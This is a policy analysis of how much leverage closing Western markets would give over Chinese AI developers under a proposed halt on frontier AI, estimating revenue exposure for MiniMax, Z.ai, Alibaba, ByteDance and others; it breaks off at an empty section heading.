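# How much leverage closing Western markets gives over foreign AI developers

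## What does closing a market have to do to restrain a foreign AI developer?

In AI policy, market exclusion is a ban on selling a foreign developer's AI models and services to customers in the states that impose it. The idea appears mostly in plans for an international halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models at great expense. Supporters of a halt fear that later models could escape human control, and they want governments to stop the work until researchers know how to do it safely.

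A halt has to cover every country that could continue the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Governments are unlikely to all agree at the same time, so some plans start with willing countries and try to make it expensive for others to stay out.

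Suppose the United States, the European Union and their allies form a coalition whose members stop building frontier models. They still build and sell the narrow or tool-like AI that their agreement permits, such as software for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. They also close their markets to AI from every state that has not joined, hoping that developers and governments there will come to value the lost sales more than their own frontier programmes. China is the outsider that matters most.

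### Where the proposal comes from

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, for meeting oversight standards. Certified states could then prohibit imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states and stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both steps a condition of certification. The proposal is modelled on existing bodies for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. A shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), suggests that a few major players could start the scheme, and that their trade policies would then give other states a reason to join.

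The 2023 scheme requires much less of an outside state than a halt would. A state can keep its AI industry and earn its certificate by regulating that industry to an agreed standard. Under a halt it would have to shut its frontier programme, so the same trade penalty would have to outweigh a far larger loss. The import bar is also broader than market exclusion as defined above. Goods that integrate AI could include cars, phones and machine tools, in which case the bar would hurt a country's exporters generally and put more pressure on its government. Customs officers would struggle to apply such a rule. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so their scheme would not cover a frontier programme inside an army.

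Later proposals for a halt rely mainly on restricting what outsiders can buy. In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, the United States and China jointly lead the coalition. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. According to the commentary, they could also bar outsiders from renting chips over the cloud or using members' AI models remotely. The articles on training, chips, research and enforcement do not specifically ban importing an outsider's AI, but Article XII lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions among the measures that members should normally try before sabotage or military force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise relies on withholding advanced chips from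 any country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

These drafts also tend to assume that China joins. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) supposes that the NATO states and China have both signed, which leaves outside only countries with much less capacity to build frontier models. Such a coalition could press the remaining states from every side, but a coalition without China would have to find other ways to apply pressure.

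The closest match to market exclusion is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong. To help a coalition with few initial members press others to join, it combines export controls on AI hardware and software with import restrictions on AI services from non-members. In the version eva b posted there, penalties escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then full economic isolation. The intended targets include the superpowers, so the restrictions could shut out American developers as easily as Chinese ones.

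An export control hurts any outside developer that depends on foreign chips, even one that sells nothing abroad, while a closed market hurts only a developer that already sells there or hopes to. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging chip supply chain, and the better that chain becomes, the more a coalition would want another way to apply pressure.

### Deterring, compelling and constraining

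A ban might restrain a foreign programme in three different ways, and evidence that it works in one of these ways is weak evidence that it works in the others.

Threatening to close a market might deter a foreign developer from starting or expanding an AI programme, if the threat comes before a company or ministry has hired the researchers, bought the chips and staked its reputation on the result. If deterrence succeeds, the coalition never has to impose a ban, because outsiders only have to believe that it would.

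Compelling a running programme to stop is harder. By then the outsider has spent money it cannot recover, and its employees, investors and officials have an interest in continuing. Once the ban is in force, the outsider has also lost its sales, and the coalition can offer only readmission. The outsider must therefore believe both that the ban would last if it continued and that the coalition would lift the ban if it stopped. Meanwhile it looks for customers elsewhere, and each one it finds makes readmission worth less. Scher and colleagues concede that there is a precedent in North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

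Alternatively, the ban might only constrain the developer, leaving its programme with less money without changing any minds outside the coalition. The programme then shrinks if no one makes up the difference. This effect doesn't depend on diplomacy or on guessing anyone's motives, but it is slow, and it disappears if a shareholder or state fund replaces the lost money. If the coalition is only months ahead when it halts, a ban that takes two years to reduce an outsider's budget comes too late to preserve that lead.

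Constraint is a question about a developer's accounts, and deterrence and compulsion are questions about a decision. They need separate measures.

### How much money a ban takes away

The first measure is the direct funding effect:

direct funding effect = (share of revenue from coalition markets × gross margin × revenue) ÷ spending on model development

Revenue exposure is the share of a developer's revenue that comes from coalition markets. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly computing. Multiplying the developer's total revenue by both gives the gross profit it would lose if excluded from those markets. Dividing that by its spending on building models shows what share of that spending the lost profit could have covered. Two invented firms show why exposure alone can mislead.

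| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100m | $100m |
| Revenue exposure | 70% | 30% |
| Gross margin | 40% | 60% |
| Gross profit lost to exclusion | $28m | $18m |
| Spending on model development | $400m | $40m |
| Direct funding effect | 7% | 45% |

A ban would restrain Firm A less than Firm B, even though it would eliminate 70% of Firm A's sales. Firm A spends four times its revenue on models, and investors already cover the gap, so the ban would add $28m to what they pay. Firm B sells mostly at home, but it funds itself from its earnings and would lose nearly half of what it spends on models. The effect of a ban depends mostly on the ratio of revenue to model spending, which is often low for a young AI company.

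Closing a market can even leave a developer with more money for models. If a company is trying to win foreign customers by charging them less than it costs to serve them, it saves money when it loses them.

The figure can be misleading in practice. Companies rarely report sales to the coalition's states separately. A Chinese company is more likely to report sales "outside mainland China", a larger category that overstates exposure. Fast-growing firms also often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If Firm A's best recent month brought in $25m, its annualised revenue would be $300m and the direct funding effect would be 21%. That may be a fair estimate for next year, but only if model spending stays at $400m, which would be unusual in this industry.

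For a large technology group, the effect of closing a market depends on which products the ban covers. Suppose a group has revenue of $10bn, $500m of it from AI, makes a tenth of its sales of every kind in coalition markets at a 40% gross margin, and spends $1bn a year on models. A ban on its AI products would cost it $20m of gross profit, or 2% of its model spending. If the coalition also shut out its online shops and phones, the loss would be $400m, or 40%. The wider ban is a much bigger act of trade policy, so the 40% figure can't be used to argue for a ban on AI products alone.

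The measure is called direct because it leaves out how investors might react. Someone who bought shares in Firm A expecting it to dominate the world market may refuse to invest more once half that market has closed. The lost investment could well exceed the $28m.

### When a loss is enough to stop a programme

The second measure is the deterrence condition. An outsider stops only if

p × C > V

where p is the chance that it gives to the ban being imposed and lasting, C is what the ban would cost it, and V is the value it places on continuing. If the ban would cost $100m and continuing is worth $40m, the outsider stops when it puts the chance above 40%. If it thinks the chance is one in five, the ban has to cost more than five times whatever the programme is worth.

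Counting everything the outsider sells in coalition markets overstates C, because the only sales it can protect by stopping are those of permitted AI. A halt ends frontier sales for members too, so a developer that gave up its frontier programme to get back into the Western market would have no new frontier models to sell there.

Suppose a developer makes $100m a year in coalition markets, $80m from frontier models and $20m from permitted AI, and its frontier programme earns another $10m at home. If it stops the programme, it keeps $20m. If it continues, it keeps $10m with the ban and all $110m without it. Stopping is therefore better only if it believes the ban is more than 90% likely. In terms of the condition, C is $20m, and V is the $10m at home plus the $80m of frontier sales multiplied by the chance that the ban never comes. Counting the whole $100m as C and only the $10m as V would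 wrongly put the threshold at 10%.

The example is deliberately extreme, but the error runs in the same direction in milder cases. Exclusion still takes away the frontier sales that the foreign developer would otherwise make while its Western competitors stopped advancing. However, those sales cannot serve as a reward for stopping.

How small C becomes depends on whether the agreement restricts existing models or only new training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members may not carry out new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic used to train a model), but they may keep running existing models. According to the draft, between 50 and 100 existing models were above that limit as of mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, exceeded it by a factor of about three. A Chinese developer whose government joined could presumably keep selling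 such models in the West, to customers who could buy nothing newer from anyone else. If the agreement also withdrew existing frontier models from sale, the developer would gain much less from regaining access to Western markets.

The coalition also has to put the condition to whoever decides whether to stop. If it excludes companies by jurisdiction, as Trager and colleagues propose, a company that stops on its own gains nothing, because its products stay banned until its government joins. A coalition that wanted companies to respond individually would have to readmit them individually and verify that each had stopped. A large technology group can weigh an AI programme against its other businesses, while a specialist AI company has none. For a government, V includes military strength, national standing and independence from foreign suppliers, which sales figures don't measure.

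The term p is the outsider's estimate of how likely the coalition is to impose the ban and keep it up after its own businesses complain. Finke observes that under most proposals to limit AI development, the agreement would eventually end. An outsider that expects the halt to lapse in a few years may decide to wait out the ban. Its estimate would also depend on what Western governments already do about Chinese AI.

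### Restrictions in force and proposed, December 2026

The United States has so far done little that resembles market exclusion. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reviewed American policy in mid-October and found no broad commercial ban. The measures it covered concerned government purchasing and the defence supply chain.

The clearest limit is a Department of Homeland Security order that, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, keeps one developer, DeepSeek, out of the systems of one customer, the federal civilian agencies. The order became public in October, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Other Chinese models have faced fewer obstacles. A US government website used a model from the Chinese group Alibaba to let the public search proposed regulations,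 according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

According to the same story, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to name it. The three people who told Reuters about the plan described it as a way to discourage use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining ground.

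Bills in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and, Zhou points out, software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would keep the models of ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, out of the Department of Defense. It also covers derivative models, so a contractor could not supply one of these models under another name after further training. Neither was law when Zhou wrote.

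A bill from April, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would instead punish conduct. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models through mass querying, and consider sanctions against them. Those could include a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to a company but not what they may buy from it or download for free. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and its models remain available to anyone.

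The fullest set of proposals came in November 2026 from the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China, after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report makes 12 recommendations, including that the government prohibit Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The committees also want a national effort to build competitive American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An ordinary American company with no government contracts could keep using Chinese models such as Qwen. This fits the two chairmen's call, in a July release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive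 and high-risk applications".

The committees' foreword also explains why a wider ban would be difficult to enforce. A user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without mentioning its origin. A ban would be easier to enforce on paying customers, but many users of open-weight models pay the developer nothing, so a ban could greatly reduce use of the models with little effect on the developer's revenue.

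American politics makes p harder to estimate. Both chairmen are Republicans, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January. Tighter chip controls have support in both parties, and the government has acted on them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres overseas. Some companies may stop using Chinese models without being told to. Cursor, a coding tool that built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi, told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

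Measures in other Western countries have also been narrow. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. Neither measure applied to other Chinese developers, and businesses in both countries could still run DeepSeek's downloadable models on their own machines.

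## How much do China's specialist AI developers earn in coalition markets?

Specialist AI developers build general-purpose models and sell access to them, so a ban on their AI products would cover everything they sell in the coalition. China has five prominent ones: MiniMax, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and StepFun. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish regular accounts, which are better evidence than what executives and investors tell reporters about private companies. However, neither company reports coalition revenue separately. MiniMax separates mainland China from the rest of the world, and Z.ai's latest results give no geographical split.

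MiniMax probably earned around $45m from coalition customers in the first half of 2026, about two-fifths of its revenue. Z.ai's figure could be well below that or somewhat above it. At both companies, the gross profit on those sales is small compared with the cost of building models.

### MiniMax

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, runs consumer apps and a platform for businesses and software developers. The apps include Hailuo AI, which generates video, and Talkie and Xingye, in which people chat with AI characters. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's listing papers. The apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 1.8 million paid. The Open Platform lets customers connect their programs to MiniMax's models through an API (application programming interface) and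 charges them mainly by the amount of text processed.

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6m, nearly four times the $30.4m of a year earlier. Customers outside mainland China paid $70.8m of that, or 60.8%, down from 71.8%. The Open Platform and other business services went from 30% of revenue to 63% over the same year, so MiniMax now earns most of its money from companies and developers.

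MiniMax did not break the $70.8m down by country. Its most recent country figures are in the *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*, also from the listing papers. The report assigns revenue to four locations based on where the customer is.

| Customer location | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $2.8m (81%) | $9.2m (30%) | $14.4m (27%) |
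| Singapore | under $0.1m | $11.5m (38%) | $13.0m (24%) |
| United States | $0.6m (17%) | $5.0m (16%) | $10.9m (20%) |
| All others | $0.1m (3%) | $4.9m (16%) | $15.1m (28%) |
| Total | $3.5m | $30.5m | $53.4m |

The United States is the only Western country listed separately in the revenue breakdown MiniMax published before its stock market listing. US revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was nearly four times that of the same months in 2024, but made up only a fifth of the total. Revenue in the "others" category grew sevenfold over the same period. MiniMax has published less detail since listing. Its *Annual Report 2025* divides the year's $79.0m in revenue only between mainland China (27.0%) and the rest of the world (73.0%).

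### From foreign revenue to coalition revenue

MiniMax has customers in more than 230 countries and regions, many of which, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, might not join a halt led by the US and the EU. Its foreign revenue also includes sales in Hong Kong, so a mainland company that buys through an office there could count as a foreign customer. A coalition ban would not affect revenue from any of these places unless they joined too.

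The Singapore line is harder to interpret. A country of about six million people is unlikely to have spent more on MiniMax's products in 2024 than mainland China did. MiniMax runs much of its business from Singapore. Its *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* lists two subsidiaries there that operate its apps, one of which also operates the Open Platform. But that can't explain the line by itself, because the table goes by the customer's location, not the seller's.

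A note on major customers in the accountants' report offers a better explanation. One unnamed customer paid MiniMax $9.4m in 2024, nearly a third of its revenue. That is more than the company earned in mainland China, in the United States or in all the "other" countries combined, so if all of that revenue was recorded under one location, it must be Singapore. MiniMax sells advertising space in its apps, partly through a mediation platform, which offers the space to several advertising networks at once. The customer for these sales is the advertiser or the platform, while the users who see the ads may live anywhere. If the large customer is an advertising platform with a regional office in Singapore, part of the Singapore revenue came from people using the apps in America or Europe.

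MiniMax has not identified the customer, so this remains a guess, but the timing of the changes in its revenue fits. Subscribers are easier to locate than an advertising network's audience. In 2024 the apps earned about $17m from advertising and from credits that users spend straight away, against less than $5m from subscriptions and other services delivered over time. In the first nine months of 2025, subscriptions and similar services brought in more than advertising and credits, and Singapore's share of revenue fell from 38% to 24%.

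Estimating MiniMax's coalition revenue for the first half of 2026 requires two assumptions. The first is that the United States provided 28% of its foreign revenue, as it did in January to September 2025. That gives $19.8m from the United States and $51.0m from other foreign countries. The second is that half of the $51.0m came from America's allies, or from people in coalition countries whose spending reached MiniMax through Singapore. Coalition revenue is then about $45m, or 39% of MiniMax's total revenue. It would be $33m (28%) if the proportion were a quarter and $58m (50%) if it were three-quarters.

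The accounts don't establish that proportion, and the assumption about geography is even weaker because MiniMax's business has changed. Its consumer apps earned 71% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 but 37% in the first half of 2026. Programmers who pay for a coding model may live in different countries from people who pay to chat with AI characters, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

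At MiniMax's gross margin of 17.9%, a ban would cost the company about $8m in gross profit, less than 3% of its research and development spending in the same six months. Even if all its foreign customers were in coalition markets, the loss would be only 4% of that spending.

The reward for stopping would also be smaller than $45m, because only sales of permitted AI would count. Video and speech generators might well qualify, but the Open Platform's coding models probably would not, unless the agreement left existing models on sale. If coalition customers buy the same mix of products as everyone else and every consumer app counts as permitted, MiniMax could protect about $17m in sales over six months by stopping. The true figure could be lower, because some of the apps run on general-purpose models.

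### Z.ai

Z.ai, the Beijing company that builds the GLM models, is slightly larger. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of RMB 954m (about $142m), five times the figure a year earlier. Cloud services, which Z.ai calls its open platform and API, brought in RMB 825m, or 86.5%. The remaining RMB 129m came from on-premise deployment, in which Z.ai installs and adapts a model on the customer's own machines.

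Foreign sales of these two kinds would respond very differently to a ban. On-premise work suits a government or state-owned company that wants to control its own AI system. If a ministry in Malaysia, for example, bought a national AI service from Z.ai, it would probably sign a contract for a single project. That contract could sharply raise the foreign share of Z.ai's revenue in the year of delivery and add nothing afterwards. The coalition also couldn't block the sale unless Malaysia joined. If Z.ai books such projects as on-premise work, they made up at most 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, even if all its on-premise customers were abroad.

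Z.ai's API revenue comes from many pay-as-you-go customers and subscribers, who can be in any country. More than 5.8 million companies and developers had registered with or used the platform by the end of June. Most of Z.ai's coalition revenue must come from the API, but its accounts don't show what share of API sales went to coalition customers. If they bought a fifth of the API services, they paid Z.ai about $25m, or 17% of its revenue. If they bought half, they paid about $61m, or 43%.

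Revenue billed to an American customer can also come from users elsewhere. Many programmers reach models through marketplaces such as OpenRouter, an American company that passes their requests on to whichever model they choose. In August Z.ai tested a new model there and on the coding tool OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha, and it became the most used model on both within a week. If Z.ai bills the marketplace, a programmer in Jakarta who uses its model there can add to its American revenue. A ban would stop that payment, but the programmer could then buy from Z.ai directly.

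Z.ai's gross profit on all its sales, in China and abroad, was RMB 252m, about 12% of its research and development spending. Losing coalition markets therefore couldn't directly cost it more than about 12% of that spending, wherever its customers are. If coalition customers bought half of its API services, the loss would be about 5%.

If demand for Z.ai's models exceeds its computing capacity, a ban could lose it less than its gross profit on coalition sales, because Chinese customers could take up some of the capacity that banned customers gave up. Z.ai reports a continuing worldwide shortage of computing power, and between January and late August it roughly doubled its average API price while usage grew more than fortyfold. Z.ai credits the higher prices to better models, but they also suggest that demand is running ahead of capacity.

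However, Z.ai had paid RMB 1.24bn in advance for computing services and other items by the end of June, ten times as much as six months earlier. Having already paid for the computing, it wouldn't save the cost of serving customers who left. Until it found new buyers or used the machines for training, it would lose nearly the full revenue from those customers. A ban might therefore hurt most in its first few months.

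### Moonshot, DeepSeek and StepFun

The available evidence does not support a coalition revenue figure for Moonshot, DeepSeek or StepFun. Revenue figures for private developers usually come from executives, investors or unnamed sources, and they tend to be annualised and are rarely split by country. Even a claim that most of a company's business is overseas can refer to users or the volume of text processed rather than revenue.

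It is hard to tell how much these developers earn in the West from what is known about their customers there. For instance, Cursor's use of Kimi may not have earned Moonshot any revenue, because Kimi is an open-weight model. The Italian and Australian measures against DeepSeek may already have reduced its sales in those countries.

At the 26% gross margin in Z.ai's published accounts, a developer's coalition revenue would have to equal 38% of its model spending for a ban to remove a tenth of that spending. At the lower margin of MiniMax, the other listed company, it would have to equal 56%. MiniMax's estimated coalition revenue is about 15% of its research and development spending. A private developer would be much more vulnerable than MiniMax if its models cost less to train, its margins were higher or it had far more Western customers.

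### The five developers compared

| Developer and period | Revenue | Outside mainland China | Main foreign countries | Main product | Coalition revenue | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53.4m | 73% | Singapore (24%), United States (20%) | Consumer apps | About $25m (47%) | Good for American sales, from audited accounts; the rest is an assumption |
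| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | $116.6m | 61% | Not reported | API and other business services | About $45m (39%); range $33m–$58m | Good for the foreign share, from unaudited accounts; weak for the coalition share |
| Z.ai, January–June 2026 | $142m | Not reported | Not reported | API | $25m–$61m if coalition customers bought 20–50% of API services | Good for revenue, from unaudited accounts; none for geography |
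| Moonshot, DeepSeek, StepFun | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | General-purpose models | No estimate | Too weak for a figure |

### Why the shares go out of date

These percentages change quickly. MiniMax earned 19% of its revenue outside mainland China in 2023, 70% in 2024, 74% in the second half of 2025 and 61% in the first half of 2026. The share fell between those two half-years even though foreign sales doubled, because mainland sales rose to more than three and a half times their earlier level.

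One successful product can change the revenue mix of a small company growing this fast. MiniMax's foreign share of revenue jumped in 2024 as its consumer apps took off, then fell in 2026 as Open Platform sales surged. At Z.ai, the API went from 15% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 26% for the full year and 86.5% in the first half of 2026. A geographical split from 2025 would be out of date for Z.ai, because it mostly installed models for individual clients that year and no longer does.

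MiniMax's foreign share of revenue fell by 11 points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, its gross profit on foreign sales rose from about 2% of research and development spending to about 4%, assuming the same margin at home and abroad. A falling foreign share therefore does not mean that a ban would hurt less, although the direct effect on funding would have been small in both periods.

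Annualised revenue is another source of confusion. MiniMax booked about $165m in the twelve months to June 2026, but doubling its revenue for the first half of the year gives $233m. It averaged about $8.5m a month in the last quarter of 2025, and if sales then grew at a steady rate, they must have grown by about 24% a month to reach the reported first-half total. June revenue would then have been about $31m, or some $370m annualised, which is more than twice the amount booked over the twelve months. Anyone who compares one developer's annualised revenue with another's booked revenue could easily mistake that gap for a difference in size.

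## How exposed are the large Chinese technology groups that also build models?

Five large Chinese groups also build general-purpose models, but unlike MiniMax and Z.ai they earn most of their money from other things. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a cloud business that rents out computing power. ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. Tencent sells games and runs the messaging app WeChat, Baidu runs a search engine, and Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and chips. Their losses from exclusion would depend mainly on how many of these products the coalition bans.

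A narrow exclusion would cover only AI models and services, such as paid access to Alibaba's Qwen models. A wide exclusion would cover everything a group sells, including TikTok, AliExpress, games and cloud computing. On the rough assumptions set out below, a narrow exclusion would make Alibaba or ByteDance lose gross profit equal to less than 2% of its spending on data centres and other equipment. Under a wide exclusion, the loss would be about 12% of that spending for Alibaba and between a fifth and a half for ByteDance, depending on which report of ByteDance's spending plans is right.

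### What the groups earn abroad

| Group and period | Revenue | Share earned abroad | Net profit | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, year to March 2026 | RMB1,024bn | About 14%, counting only international commerce | RMB102bn | RMB126bn |
| Alibaba, April–September 2026 | RMB540bn | 10–16% in the June quarter, before any cloud sales | RMB75bn | RMB118bn |
| ByteDance, 2025 | Not published | Just over 30% | About $50bn, or far less on another accounting basis | About $25bn |
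| ByteDance, January–June 2026 | Not published; up about 30% | No figure | $20bn | Up to $70bn under discussion for the full year |
| Tencent, January–September 2026 | RMB609bn | About 9% in the third quarter, counting only games | RMB178bn | RMB166bn |
| Baidu, April–June 2026 | Down 4% on a year earlier | No figure | RMB2.3bn | RMB11.4bn |
| Huawei | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

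None of these groups publishes a figure for the coalition, and Alibaba publishes no geographical split. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) explains that this is because substantially all of its revenue arises within China. Yet its international commerce division had revenue of RMB144.2bn in the year to March, about 14% of the group total of RMB1,024bn given in Zhitong's *Alibaba-W released its annual performance, with revenue of 1,023.67 billion yuan* (2026). The statement and the figure may both be fair. When a merchant in Shenzhen pays AliExpress a fee to reach a shopper in Spain, Alibaba can count that fee as Chinese revenue, but a ban on AliExpress in Spain would still end it.

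Only some of that RMB144.2bn comes from coalition customers. Besides AliExpress, the division includes Lazada, which sells in Southeast Asia, and Trendyol, the largest shopping site in Türkiye. Türkiye belongs to NATO but might stay out of a halt. Alibaba has since reorganised its accounts, and its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists RMB27.8bn for International E-commerce and RMB13.9bn for Global Wholesale, out of RMB269.0bn for the group. The new accounts have no separate line for 1688.com, a wholesale site for buyers inside China, so Global Wholesale probably includes it.

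ByteDance is private, so its figures come from press sources. Foreign sales passed 30% of its revenue for the first time in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, according to Chinese media reports relayed in VnEconomy's *Chi tiêu mạnh cho AI, lợi nhuận năm 2025 của công ty* (2026). They grew by nearly 50%, while sales in China grew by about 20%. The fastest growth came from TikTok Shop, which sells goods inside the app. ByteDance's share of American sales may have fallen since January 2026, when it moved TikTok's US business into a joint venture in which it holds 19.9%. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold the rest. A coalition that banned TikTok in the United States would now be acting against a company mostly owned by others.

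Tencent reports foreign revenue only for games. Its foreign games revenue was RMB77.4bn in 2025, about a tenth of its total revenue, according to The Standard's *Tencent profit rises 16pc to 2248b yuan in 2025*. In the third quarter of 2026 it was RMB18.9bn, 9% less than a year earlier. Tencent also sells cloud services abroad, so its total foreign share must be somewhat higher.

A large part of the games revenue could well come from coalition countries. *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%* (张, 2026) lists Supercell, Techland and Funcom among Tencent's foreign studios, and all three are European. It also cites outside data on a new Monster Hunter mobile game, which earns 79% of its revenue in Japan and 13% in the United States. However, one recent release can't represent the whole catalogue. A coalition would also have to decide whether a game made in Helsinki counts as Chinese because Tencent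 controls the studio.

The best evidence for Baidu is indirect. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators, earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home. ByteDance evidently earns less than that at home, so the estimate can't hold for every group, but it is plausible for Baidu, whose main product is a Chinese search engine. Huawei's accounts would not show how much it depends on Western markets, because they combine Europe with the Middle East and Africa. Huawei lost most of its American business long ago, so a wide exclusion would mainly affect its sales in Europe and allied parts of Asia.

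### How sales at home pay for models

Alibaba's June-quarter accounts show that it funds its frontier AI programme mainly from e-commerce. Merchants on its Chinese sites paid RMB82.5bn for advertising and commissions, and its e-commerce businesses as a whole earned an adjusted profit of RMB39.7bn. The AI Labs and Applications division, which builds the Qwen models and the apps that use them, lost RMB13.9bn on revenue of RMB3.3bn. E-commerce profit covered that loss nearly three times over, and the cloud business added a profit of RMB5.6bn.

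However, those profits did not cover the cost of the data centres. Alibaba's capital spending in the quarter was RMB67.7bn and its cash from operations was RMB22.9bn, so it had to find about RMB45bn elsewhere. It spent another RMB50.5bn in the September quarter, according to *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). The company had sold about $10bn of new shares in August to help pay for computing.

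Alibaba (2026) reported a cash outflow of RMB79bn, after capital spending, over the six months to September, and held RMB488bn in cash and liquid investments at the end of that period. At that rate the reserve would last about three years. The reported net profit of RMB75bn is a poor guide to what Alibaba can spend, because much of it came from investment gains. Excluding those and other one-off items, net profit was RMB41bn.

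Tencent earns more and has begun to spend at a similar rate. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an operating profit of RMB241.6bn on revenue of RMB751.8bn. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was RMB81.4bn, almost as much as in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). That was more than its net profit of RMB63.6bn. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus RMB69.1bn, but the company told investors it would have been positive by RMB16.9bn without advance payments for computing, as The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports.

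ByteDance has the most ambitious plans and the least reliable numbers. The widely repeated claim that it might spend up to $70bn in 2026, and pay for much of this from profit, comes from one Bloomberg report in May that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Straits Times reprinted it as *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The sources described the numbers as preliminary and subject to change at least every quarter. They put 2025 spending at about $25bn and profit at about $50bn, and said ByteDance had discussed spending roughly $100bn in 2027 if conditions were good. ByteDance did not comment.

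A second account of ByteDance's 2026 capital spending is much lower. In the same month, Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported a rise of at least 25%, with a larger share going to Chinese chips to reduce geopolitical risk. 林 (2026), in *拚AI霸權 字節跳動資本支出擬倍增至700億美元*, reports both accounts and puts the lower one at about $30bn for AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's figure covers data centres "and other AI infrastructure", so a difference in definition probably doesn't explain the $40bn gap. The calculations below use both figures.

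ByteDance's profit is also disputed. Chinese media reported that its net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, which the South China Morning Post took to mean a profit of around $10bn. Li Liang, a Douyin executive, replied that this measure included the cost of employees' share options and did not reflect the underlying business. Later evidence fits a higher profit better. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20bn in the first half of 2026, which implies $20bn to $22bn in the first half of 2025 alone.

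ByteDance's 2025 profit would cover about 70% of the $70bn cost of a year's equipment, and its 2026 profit, at the first-half rate of $20bn every six months, would cover less than 60%. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so the company would have more to spend than its profit, but it would probably still need outside money. Banks were reportedly arranging a large loan in September.

Baidu has much less financial room. Caixin Global (2026) reports that its capital spending in the June quarter was RMB11.4bn, about five times its net profit. According to the same article, the credit-rating agency Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend a combined $140bn to $165bn a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65bn in 2025. Moody's also expects several of them to run negative free cash flow, though their large cash reserves give them time.

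### A narrow ban and a wide ban, in numbers

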